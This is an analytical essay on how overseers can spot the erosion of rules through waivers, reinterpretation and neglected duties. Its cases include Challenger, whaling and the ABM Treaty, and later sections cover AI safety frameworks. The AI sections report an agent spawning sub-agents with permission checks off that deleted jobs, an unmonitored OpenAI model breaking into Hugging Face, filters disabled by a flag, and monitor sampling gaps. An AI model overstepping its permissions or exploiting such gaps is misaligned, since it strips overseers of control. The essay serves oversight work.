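NASA's managers also had to renew their waiver for each flight, and they did so until a space shuttle broke apart. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that hot gas had burned through the main O-ring in one joint and damaged the backup. In July, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center imposed a launch constraint, which barred the shuttle from flying until engineers solved the problem or a manager waived the constraint.

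Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived a launch constraint concerning the seals in one booster joint for six flights in a row. On 28 January 1986, gas escaped through another booster joint with the same kind of seals, and Challenger's seven crew members died.

The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found that the senior managers responsible for the launch had not known about the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers. No system required anyone to tell them. The register also wrongly listed the O-ring problem as closed. Staff had closed it five days before the launch at the request of the booster's manufacturer, while engineers were still working on a better joint. Mulloy told the commission this entry was a mistake. Because of the entry, the constraint did not come up as an open problem in the final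 review.

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who spent years studying the records, found in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that Mulloy and the other managers had followed NASA's procedures and had a technical argument for each flight. Each time the shuttle came back with damaged seals, they treated the damage as expected, a process she called the normalization of deviance. If she is right, an auditor who checked only whether each waiver had a signature and a reason would have passed all six.

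The safe returns were also much weaker evidence than they seemed. If a defect destroys one flight in 25, the chance of six safe flights in a row is 0.96<sup>6</sup>, or about 78%. So an overseer should not accept "nothing has gone wrong so far" as a new reason to renew a waiver.

The strawberry growers and the shuttle managers had the same renewal rate on paper. But the growers had to persuade people outside their industry to renew their exemptions, and the amount they were allowed to use fell. Mulloy granted the shuttle waivers for a project he ran himself, and the constraint never stopped a flight.

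### Does the activity fit the reason? Japan's research whaling

The 1946 whaling convention allows a government to issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". After the International Whaling Commission halted commercial whaling in the 1980s, Japan issued such permits every year and sold the meat, which the convention also allows. Japan began its second Antarctic research programme, JARPA II, in 2005. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, arguing that the programme was commercial whaling labelled as research.

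In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the Court asked whether the design and implementation of Japan's programme were reasonable for achieving its stated aims, rather than trying to discover what Japanese officials really wanted. It considered the use of lethal methods, how Japan chose its sample sizes, the planned and actual catches, the timetable, the scientific results and the links with other research.

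| | Planned catch | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| **Minke whales** | About 850 a year | 853 in the first season, 170 in 2010–11, 103 in 2012–13 |
| **Fin whales** | 50 a year in the full programme | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| **Humpback whales** | 50 a year in the full programme | None |

Protests, a fire that damaged the factory ship, and a diplomatic decision to suspend the humpback hunt all contributed to Japan's shortfall. But Japan had justified its large minke target partly by the need to study how the three species competed for food, and it was now catching almost only minkes. Catching 103 minke whales should have forced a redesign if the programme needed 850 a year, and if 103 were enough, Japan had no scientific reason to plan for 850. Japan kept its aims and targets unchanged and said it could still get useful results from the smaller catch.

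The programme also produced little research. Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales under it but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales and did not address the programme's aims. The Court decided by 12 votes to 4 that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them.

Judge Hisashi Owada dissented, objecting that the convention leaves these decisions to the government issuing the permits and that the Court had started to judge the quality of the science. His objection has some merit, since the word "reasonable" gives a judge much discretion. But if that government's own judgment were sufficient, the exception would have no limit.

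An overseer can apply the Court's test to almost any exception without proving bad faith. Suppose the Export Office grants exceptions for 30 furnaces a year as urgent replacements for burned-out ones. If Country X has 150 furnaces and each lasts about 15 years, around ten should burn out each year. The Office then has to explain the other 20.

The ruling had a limited effect on whaling itself. Japan cancelled its next Antarctic hunt, then started a new research programme in 2015 with a target of 333 minke whales a year. In 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission and openly resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

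### The secret exemptions under the Iran nuclear deal

Australia could compare Japan's catches with its plans because both were public. In September 2016 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, described exemptions from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal that outsiders had not been able to see. The deal capped Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kg. According to the institute, the Joint Commission, a committee of the deal's parties, had agreed not to count some uranium in waste and other forms that it considered unrecoverable. The institute said the commission had also let Iran keep using 19 "hot cells", shielded chambers for handling radioactive material, that exceeded the deal's size limit. The institute, whose report relied on unnamed officials, concluded that some Iranian facilities would not have met the deal's requirements in January 2016 without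 the exemptions.

Obama administration officials rejected this account. They said the commission had not loosened Iran's commitments, that handling such practical questions was the commission's job, and that the deal made its work confidential. They also said they had kept Congress informed, though some members said they had not heard of the exemptions.

The officials had a good case on the hot cells, because the deal's text expressly allowed the commission to approve larger ones. The uranium exclusion is harder to judge, because the institute did not know how much the commission had excluded. Leaving out material that nobody can recover may have been sensible, since it is no use for a bomb. But international inspectors reported that Iran's stock was below 300 kg without listing what was excluded, so a reader could not tell whether the exclusion was trivial or large.

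The parties published the commission's decisions that December, so they probably hadn't needed to keep them secret. Even when the details of an exception must stay confidential, the overseer can ask for its scope in numbers. The parties could have answered most of the criticism with one sentence stating how many kilograms they had excluded and why nobody could recover the material.

### Anthropic's filters, off for eleven months

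In all these cases, somebody decided to make an exception, but in software a rule can also stop applying because of a setting that nobody thinks of as a decision.

Anthropic uses filters, which it calls blocking classifiers, to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The company disclosed this on 14 August in its *Risk Report* (2026). About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors' checks could not have stopped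 even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about.

The cause was a flag, a setting attached to the traffic, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the filters would have caught. Reviewers therefore received no alerts from these platforms, just as they would have if there had been nothing to report. The gap had existed since the safeguards began, so there was no sudden drop in alerts for anyone to notice.

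Anthropic's February Risk Report examined universal jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards on a wide range of questions. It did not treat the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk, but the contractors using them did not need a jailbreak. Mowshowitz said that if someone told him they had got round the filters, he would now think it quite likely that they had avoided them entirely instead of finding a jailbreak.

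Because Anthropic had kept the raw transcripts, it could search them afterwards. It had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message that a person had sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's own teams** | 757 | No reading reported |
| **Contractors paid to test the safeguards by attacking them ("red-teaming")** | 378 | 30 chosen at random |
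| **Everyone else** | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and it thinks serious help with a weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks.

That is reassuring, but less so for the red-teamers. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and a red-teaming role would have given that person an excuse for asking about weapons. Yet staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts. Even if 34 had contained real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in 20. Short conversations also don't rule out repeated use, because the average contractor had more than 2,600 exchanges. The search could find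 only what Sonnet 5 recognised as harmful.

Anthropic also corrected its February report, which had rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low". It now says the rating should have been "low", and that the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Such public corrections are unusual and to the company's credit. The models and filters had not changed, so the correction also shows how much a risk rating depends on an accurate list of exceptions.

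### Finding exceptions that nobody recorded

Anthropic reported the gap as an oversight, and nothing published so far suggests that anyone chose to exempt the contractors, so it is not an example of officials using exceptions to weaken a rule. But deliberate exceptions in software work through the same kind of setting. A company may have good reasons to switch filters off, such as letting red-teamers test the underlying model. If the setting also switches off the logs, or comes to cover people the approver didn't have in mind, even a well-justified exception can grow without anyone noticing.

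Anthropic had anticipated part of this problem. In plans published in October 2024, it wrote that it would adjust safeguards for certain partners only after assessing their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. It called this vetting a "compensating control", which is the substitute safeguard in the register above. On the feedback platforms, the filters were off and Anthropic had not done the vetting.

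An overseer who compiles a register from approval forms would have found nothing, because there was no approval. The register also has to start from the systems themselves:

- **List the settings.** Engineers can search the code for every setting that turns a safeguard off, and each one needs an owner, a scope and an expiry date.
- **Compare the totals.** If a company's models handled a billion exchanges in a year and its filters checked 867 million, it has 133 million to explain.
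- **Test every route.** A tester can send a harmless request that the filter should always block through each platform. If the model answers, the filter is off, whatever the logs contain.
- **Question silence.** Red-teamers were deliberately asking for dangerous material, so a complete lack of alerts from their platform should have looked suspicious.
- **Keep logging separate.** Turning off a block should never turn off the record of what the block would have caught.

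For another incident in the August report, Anthropic lacked records like the transcripts it could search in the contractors' case. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company's monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents, so staff found out only from the damage. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete just its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

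Monitoring can also be partial, and a register that lists it only as "on" then leaves out most of the exception. At the time of the August report, one of Anthropic's monitors checked 25% of the higher-impact actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic in which models used tools. Sampling can be a sensible way to save money, but the overseer still needs to know the percentage, because this monitor would miss a serious but rare event in that other traffic 499 times out of 500.

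Anthropic has since tightened some of this. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It also asked every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. These controls should prevent some accidents, but a manager with the authority to override them can still grant an exception on purpose. Such exceptions belong in the register with a name and an end date.

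## Recognising when unchanged words are given a new meaning

When officials decide that a rule never covered a case, the case does not appear in a register of exceptions. Under its memo on "military use", the Export Office stopped counting the private firm making missile casings as a military buyer, so nobody had to grant the firm an exception. To catch this, an overseer has to compare what the words meant when the country adopted the rule with what officials now take them to mean.

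A new reading is not suspicious in itself, because rule writers cannot foresee every case and somebody has to decide how old words apply to new facts. International lawyers have long had to tell honest readings from convenient ones, usually without a court to settle disputes. Their methods also work for other kinds of commitment.

### Four questions from treaty law

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the standard method for interpreting treaties. Article 31 requires a reader to interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The reader must also consider any later agreement between the parties on the treaty's meaning, and how the parties have since applied it, if their practice shows that they agree on that meaning.

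Article 32 always lets the reader use the drafting record and the circumstances in which the parties signed to confirm a meaning. The reader may use them to determine the meaning only if the Article 31 method leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or produces a plainly absurd or unreasonable result. The order matters because negotiators try out many positions that they later drop, so a lawyer who starts with the drafting record can find a quotation to support almost any reading.

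The convention covers treaties between states, but courts use similar ideas for statutes and contracts. An overseer can turn them into four questions, which the furnace memo would answer badly:

| Question | Basis in the convention | The memo on "military use" |
|---|---|---|
| **Did this reading exist before anyone needed it?** | Later practice | For years the Office treated such contractors as military buyers |
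| **Does it leave any words without effect?** | Ordinary meaning, good faith | If only the armed forces count, officials have little "significant risk" left to assess |
| **What did its author tell others the words meant?** | Drafting record | The minister told parliament that the rule would keep furnaces out of the missile programme |
| **Would its author accept it from a rival?** | Good faith | The country would protest if a partner sold furnaces to the same firm |

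No single answer settles whether the meaning has changed. A reading may be new only because the case is new, and lawyers sometimes repeat themselves, so a redundant phrase is weak evidence. The question about rivals is the easiest to answer dishonestly, and it works best when the overseer asks it before the party knows which side of the argument it will be on.

### The "broad interpretation" of the ABM Treaty

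The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only a small number of interceptors, at fixed sites on land, to defend against each other's long-range missiles. In Article V, they promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

In 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which explored lasers and other weapons in orbit. Its engineers would eventually want to test components in space, which Article V seemed to forbid. On 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed such testing and development and banned only deployment.

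The legal argument came from Abraham Sofaer, a former federal judge who had become the State Department's legal adviser that year. It had four steps:

1. Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Sofaer took this list to limit the definition to the technology of 1972.
2. Article V therefore banned only space-based versions of that technology.
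3. In Agreed Statement D, attached to the treaty, the parties promised to discuss specific limits if anyone created ABM systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. Sofaer argued that they would not have needed this promise if Article V already banned such systems in space.
4. Since the text was at least ambiguous, he turned to the secret negotiating record. He concluded that the Soviet negotiators had refused to accept a ban on future technology.

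The two readings differed over one kind of system:

| System | Traditional reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Interceptor missile in space** | No development, testing or deployment | The same |
| **Laser at a fixed site on land** | Development and testing allowed; deployment only if the parties agree | The same |
| **Laser in space** | No development, testing or deployment | Development and testing allowed; deployment only if the parties agree |

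Abram Chayes, a former legal adviser to the State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes answered Sofaer in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1986. On the traditional reading, "currently" introduces a list of examples that can grow. Statement D itself applies the term "ABM systems" to devices based on other physical principles, which makes no sense if the term covers only the technology of 1972. The statement also has a purpose without Sofaer's reading, because it governs lasers at fixed land sites, where Article V does not apply. His reading would instead deprive Article V of most of its effect, because the ban on space-based defences would leave out the technologies that made such defences attractive.

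Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, studied the classified record and then addressed the rest of the evidence in three Senate speeches in March 1987. They covered what officials had told senators in 1972, how the parties had behaved since then, and what the negotiators had said to each other.

The 1972 hearings provided the strongest evidence against Sofaer's case. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had told senators in writing that the treaty prohibited developing and testing space-based ABM systems but did not restrict research on lasers for fixed land sites. Senator James Buckley objected that the treaty would prevent the United States from testing a laser defence in space, and was one of only two senators to vote against it. Practice after 1972 also contradicted Sofaer. As late as the mid-1980s, the Reagan administration was telling Congress in its reports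 that the ban on space-based systems covered directed-energy weapons. Nunn acknowledged that the evidence from the negotiations was somewhat ambiguous but found that most of it supported the traditional reading.

Some evidence supported Sofaer. In 1972 the Soviet defence minister, Andrei Grechko, had said that the treaty did not limit research and experimental work on missile defence. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty, came to accept the broad reading. But Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, and John Rhinelander, its legal adviser, rejected it.

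Sofaer also argued that if Moscow had never accepted a ban on future technology, Washington could not hold it to one, so the United States should not bind itself alone. That would have been persuasive if the Soviet government had claimed the same freedom. But within two weeks of McFarlane's interview, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, wrote in *Pravda* that the treaty banned testing space-based systems of any kind. The Reagan administration was also reluctant to accept convenient Soviet readings. It rejected Moscow's explanation that a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow early-warning radars, was for tracking satellites. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar was a violation.

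The administration never ran the programme under the broad reading. After protests from Congress and from allies, Secretary of State George Shultz announced in October 1985 that the administration considered the broad reading fully justified but would keep to the traditional one. Congress then used its control of the budget to hold the administration to that promise. In 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading, and in 2002 President George W. Bush openly withdrew from the treaty after giving the required six months' notice.

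The Senate also tried to stop the tactic from being used again. In May 1988, it voted 72 to 27 to attach a condition to its approval of a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The condition required the United States to interpret that treaty as the president and the Senate understood it at the time of approval, based on the text and on what officials had authoritatively told senators. A president who wanted a different reading would need an act of Congress or the Senate's consent to a new agreement. Reagan objected that such a condition could not change his constitutional powers.

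The condition is a good model, whatever its constitutional force, because it makes explanations given during approval part of the commitment. Sofaer could defend his position as long as the ABM dispute was about the grammar of "currently consisting of". He lost mainly because senators had asked about lasers in 1972, an official had answered in writing, and the Senate had printed the answer.

### OpenAI's reading of its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex

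In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level could help cause significant cyber harm, especially if people used it at scale.

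OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards against misalignment in models with high cyber capability, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. If so, the company broke its own framework and therefore California's SB 53, which makes such frameworks binding.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". In its view, a model needed the extra safeguards only if it had high cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to operate independently for long periods). Its tests and its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

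This dispute mixes the question of whether the framework makes autonomy a condition with the question of whether the model was autonomous. OpenAI could be right about the condition and still be wrong about whether the model met it.

OpenAI's reading looks weak on timing. The company said it had clarified the wording in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level. It therefore announced the extra condition just when a model first needed it. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. An internal document from 2025 containing the same reading would largely answer this objection, but OpenAI has not publicly pointed to one.

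The reading does better on effect and purpose. The clause would still apply to a model that was both skilled at hacking and able to act alone, so none of its words become useless. A model that cannot work unsupervised for long is also plausibly less able to carry out its own plans, so a drafter could well have intended to require both abilities.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for the condition it added, long-range autonomy, and relied on proxy evaluations while it developed better tests. The framework classed long-range autonomy as a "research category", an ability that the company was studying but had not yet given thresholds. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. On OpenAI's reading, the trigger depended not only on the cyber rating, which the company had announced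 publicly, but also on an internal judgment that outsiders could not check.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the text was clear and that OpenAI was calling it ambiguous to avoid admitting that it had not followed its plan. But even if the text was ambiguous, OpenAI wrote it alone, unlike treaty partners, who draft their text together, and could have amended it at any time before the release. Courts often read an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it, and an overseer has good reason to read a company's published promises the same way. Otherwise the company would benefit from vague drafting twice, first when it reassures the public and again when the company is given the benefit of the doubt.

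The equivalent of the ABM negotiating record would be OpenAI's drafts of the clause, its guidance to staff, and its notes on how it expected to treat the first model at the "High" level. California's Attorney General could obtain these much more easily than a watchdog group could. In February that office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No charge, settlement or clearance appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the clause's meaning is still unsettled.

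### Amending a definition as the trigger nears

A company can also change a commitment's wording shortly before the commitment would apply. Anthropic amended definitions or standards in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) four times between May 2025 and July 2026, each time for an ability that its models had reached or might soon reach. Anthropic published these revisions rather than reinterpreting the existing text, so they do not fit the definition of administrative erosion. They still deserve an overseer's attention, because a threshold offers no protection if the company moves it whenever a model approaches it, even if the company does so openly.

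| Version | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **2.2, May 2025** | Security standard no longer covers attacks by sophisticated insiders | Easier to meet |
| **3.1, April 2026** | New definition of automated AI research | Anthropic called it mostly clarification, with "some substantive changes" |
| **3.3, May 2026** | New definition of help with novel weapons | Harder to reach in one respect, easier in another |
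| **3.4, July 2026** | Two further conditions for automated AI research | Harder to reach |

#### Insiders

Version 2.2 changed the ASL-3 security standard, which protects a model's weights, the files a thief would need to run it. The earlier text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state from the threats the standard had to protect against. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic explained that its main fear about weapons was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which it considered more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. It believed that the few employees capable of stealing the model did not change the risk much.

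Eight days after the change, Anthropic announced that it had put ASL-3 protections in place for a new model. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the company for weakening the standard just before it had to meet it. The explanation for the change is plausible but incomplete, because a single thief could post the weights online, and the number of people using the unguarded model would then have little to do with how many employees could steal it. The timing does not prove that Anthropic would have failed the old standard. The company could have removed most of the doubt by stating whether it met the old standard on the day of the change.

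#### Novel weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) applied its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as a team with expert support and moderate resources. The weapons had to be capable of far more damage than COVID-19.

Under the wording introduced in version 3.3, a model has to be able to stand in for scarce human experts. A well-funded team using it must be able to design and deploy a weapon that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon now needs to be capable of harm comparable to or worse than COVID-19's.

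Replacing an expert is harder than helping a team, so a model that only speeds up an expert's work might have met the old definition and not the new one. However, the new definition requires less damage, and its fixed date prevents Anthropic from comparing each model with the previous one and finding that none added much. Anthropic's stated reason was that the new definition would "better track the threat model of concern", which is too brief for an outsider to judge whether the trade-off was a good one.

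#### Automated research

The hardest definition concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Under version 3.1, Anthropic would consider progress dramatically accelerated if it saw capabilities improving, or expected them to improve, at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. It also had to be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling and that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration".

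Doubling the rate means fitting two years' progress into one. In the policy's example, a company normally triples its computing power and triples the efficiency of its algorithms each year, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, it would make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

In version 3.4, Anthropic added that the rate must also be double the fastest it had sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to research. It also replaced "could lead" with "seems likely to lead". Invented figures show what the added comparison does:

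| | Points gained per year on an index of ability |
|---|---|
| **Fastest past rate, before AI helped much** | 10 |
| **Rate now if AI did not help, because new ideas are harder to find** | 5 |
| **Actual rate now, with AI's help** | 10 |

Ten is double five, so the company passes version 3.1's test of pace. Under version 3.4 it would also need to reach 20.

Anthropic explained that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady overall pace would not count, even if AI was responsible for much of it. The company also admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". Its reason is good, and a past rate is easier to check than an estimate of what would have happened without AI. But the policy's description of this threshold includes other dangers. By that stage, AI systems might be doing much of the research behind the company's risk assessments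 and be able to manipulate the evidence. That danger comes from relying on AI, so it would exist in the example above even though progress was no faster than before.

Version 3.4's test of acceleration is stricter than version 3.1's, because it added conditions and removed none. An overseer should therefore ask the company to apply both definitions to its current models and publish both results. Similarly, a business that changes its accounting policy must normally restate the previous year's figures, so that investors can see how much of any improvement comes from the new method.

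### Whether Anthropic had already crossed the line

The July revision took effect a week before 15 July, the date by which METR thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold. If the call was close under version 3.4, it was at least as close under the previous wording. There is no published assessment under that earlier wording, although the revision would have made the most difference in a close case.

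The company's statements about its speed-up changed quickly during the autumn:

| Date | Statement | Account of the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| **August** | Public Risk Report | Less than a factor of 2 |
| **August** | Private Risk Report | Just below 2, but "plausible we do exceed" it |
| **Late September** | Technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| **2 November** | Stock market filing | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
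| **9 November** | Technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| **10 November** | Stock market filing | Anthropic has met the threshold |

The September figure comes from Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic's public statement in August was defensible as a best guess. Brinsa reported that the company thought its private central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would be a gain of about 76 times in a year instead of 81. METR rightly suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", because readers needed to know how near the line the company was as well as which side it preferred.

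By October, METR's central view was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report.

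That conclusion may be correct, but it does not follow from METR's public numbers alone. The policy requires double the *fastest* sustained rate without much AI help, and METR noted that a slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later rise look larger. The policy also refers to capabilities overall, while METR's evidence was strongest for tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. So even people who agree on a measurement of about two can disagree about whether Anthropic had met its definition.

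Anthropic's finding on 10 November relied partly on forecasts, which the policy allows because it covers a doubling that the company observes "or expect[s]". Zinner pointed out that a forecast can be useful here because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for them may act too late.

If Anthropic asked in August only whether its current pace had doubled, it gave the words "or expect" no effect. To check, an overseer would need to know when the company's forecasts first showed a doubling. If that happened in July, Anthropic should have declared the threshold met in the August report, but if it happened in October, the November announcement was prompt. Outsiders cannot determine the date. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing, and the filing does not identify the models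 or give the expected speed-up.

In November, at least, Anthropic strengthened its commitment by choosing the reading that made its threshold easier to meet. It gave up little in one respect, because reaching the threshold does not oblige it to stop anything. But reaching the threshold does commit Anthropic to plans for far stronger security and for logging all its critical AI development, and an overseer can now check its progress on both.

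### OpenAI's rewrite of its framework

In August 2026, OpenAI found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version of the framework required the company to halt further development of a model at that level until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI had decided to rewrite the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's new safety measures to the evidence about Astra and to an incident in which one of its unreleased models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had not been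 monitoring that model, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

This has some bearing on the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, although the two models were different. In February OpenAI left out safeguards because it judged that a model lacked an ability that OpenAI could not measure well. The Hugging Face incident showed that such judgments could be wrong and what the consequences could be.

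In August, OpenAI was rewriting its rules while a model approached the highest threshold in them, which would have given an overseer good reason to worry. OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold rather than wait for easier wording. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold under the existing framework, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

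Constantin reported that OpenAI also added monitoring that would check every token a model processes and aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It would use about 20% more computing. OpenAI made this monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its most capable models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI published its safeguards for research, internal use and public release on 18 November. It trains models in environments without internet access, stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

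Those are changes of practice. A replacement for the framework itself does not appear to have come out by early December, so nobody can yet tell whether the rewrite will strengthen or weaken it. When the new text does appear, an overseer should compare four points with the April 2025 version:

- **The Critical threshold.** If the new definition is narrower, OpenAI should state whether Astra would still meet it.
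- **The halt.** The new text may keep the duty to stop development, or it may replace the duty with something like the "strong argument" in Anthropic's policy.
- **Autonomy.** OpenAI called the clause on misalignment safeguards ambiguous in February. It can now state outright whether high cyber capability is enough to trigger them, and if autonomy is also necessary, how it will measure that.
- **The new monitoring.** If the 30-minute alerts and 35-second shutdowns go into the framework, SB 53 will require OpenAI to keep to them. If they stay in blog posts, the company can relax them without amending anything.

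## Finding duties that nobody carries out

When officials stop carrying out a duty, they give the overseer no new interpretation of the rule to dispute. The overseer has to find the omission by comparing what the officials did with the duty table.

### Measures of neglect

At the Export Office, five inspectors made 12 visits each and covered all 60 furnaces. Once four of them had left, the Office could make only about 12 visits a year, whatever its annual plan promised. An overseer with the staff list could have predicted the collapse before the Office missed a single visit. Suppose the overseer looks at the year in which the Office made nine visits:

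| Measure | First year | Year of nine visits | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspectors employed, out of those needed** | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Inspectors may spend their time on other work |
| **Visits made, out of those due** | 60 of 60 | 9 of 60 | The Office may count a phone call as a visit |
| **Average delay of completed visits** | 4 days | 10 days | It leaves out visits that never happened |
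| **Violations found** | 6 | 1 | Fewer visits turn up fewer violations |
| **Fines imposed** | 5 | 0 | Fines may be too small to deter anyone |

The average delay of ten days looks tolerable because it covers only the nine visits that took place. If the other 51 are on average 180 days overdue, the average delay for all 60 is about 155 days. An overseer should count the delay on every unfinished task from its due date to the present.

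Inspectors found violations at 10% of the furnaces they visited in the first year and at 11% in the later one. The fall in the number of violations found is therefore not evidence that exporters behaved better, though the minister might also present it that way. If the later year's nine visits were a fair sample, inspectors probably missed another five or six violations at the furnaces they did not visit, but nine visits are too few for a firm estimate.

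The overseer should compare the Office's budget with the cost of the duty, not with the previous year's budget. If a visit costs $5,000, the Office needs $300,000 a year to make 60 visits. A minister who provides $60,000 a year for two years can truthfully deny cutting the budget, but the money pays for only 12 visits a year. The overseer should also check how much of the budget the Office spent, since a vacant post can stay in the budget for years.

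All these measures work only if somebody wrote down how much work was due and when. Without an interim deadline, a party can do almost nothing for years without being late.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models.

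The promise contains a percentage and a period, so it looks easy to check. In May 2024, however, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the company had never set clear metrics for calculating the 20%. According to one of his sources, the team did not know which of several schedules applied:

| Possible reading | Due in the first year | Due in the fourth year |
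|---|---|---|
| **20% every year** | 20% | 20% |
| **20% in total, spread evenly** | 5% | 5% |
| **20% in total, mostly at the end** | 1% to 2% | 14% to 17% |

Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all said it had never received close to 20%. OpenAI's leadership set computing budgets every quarter and routinely turned down the team's requests for more. In April 2026, Tech Brew relayed a *New Yorker* report that the team had received about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

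On the last reading in the table, even that would have been enough for the first year, and nobody could say before July 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise. It also matters which total the 1% to 2% is a share of, because the pledge was based on what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's supply had tripled since then, 2% of the new total would be 6% of the old one.

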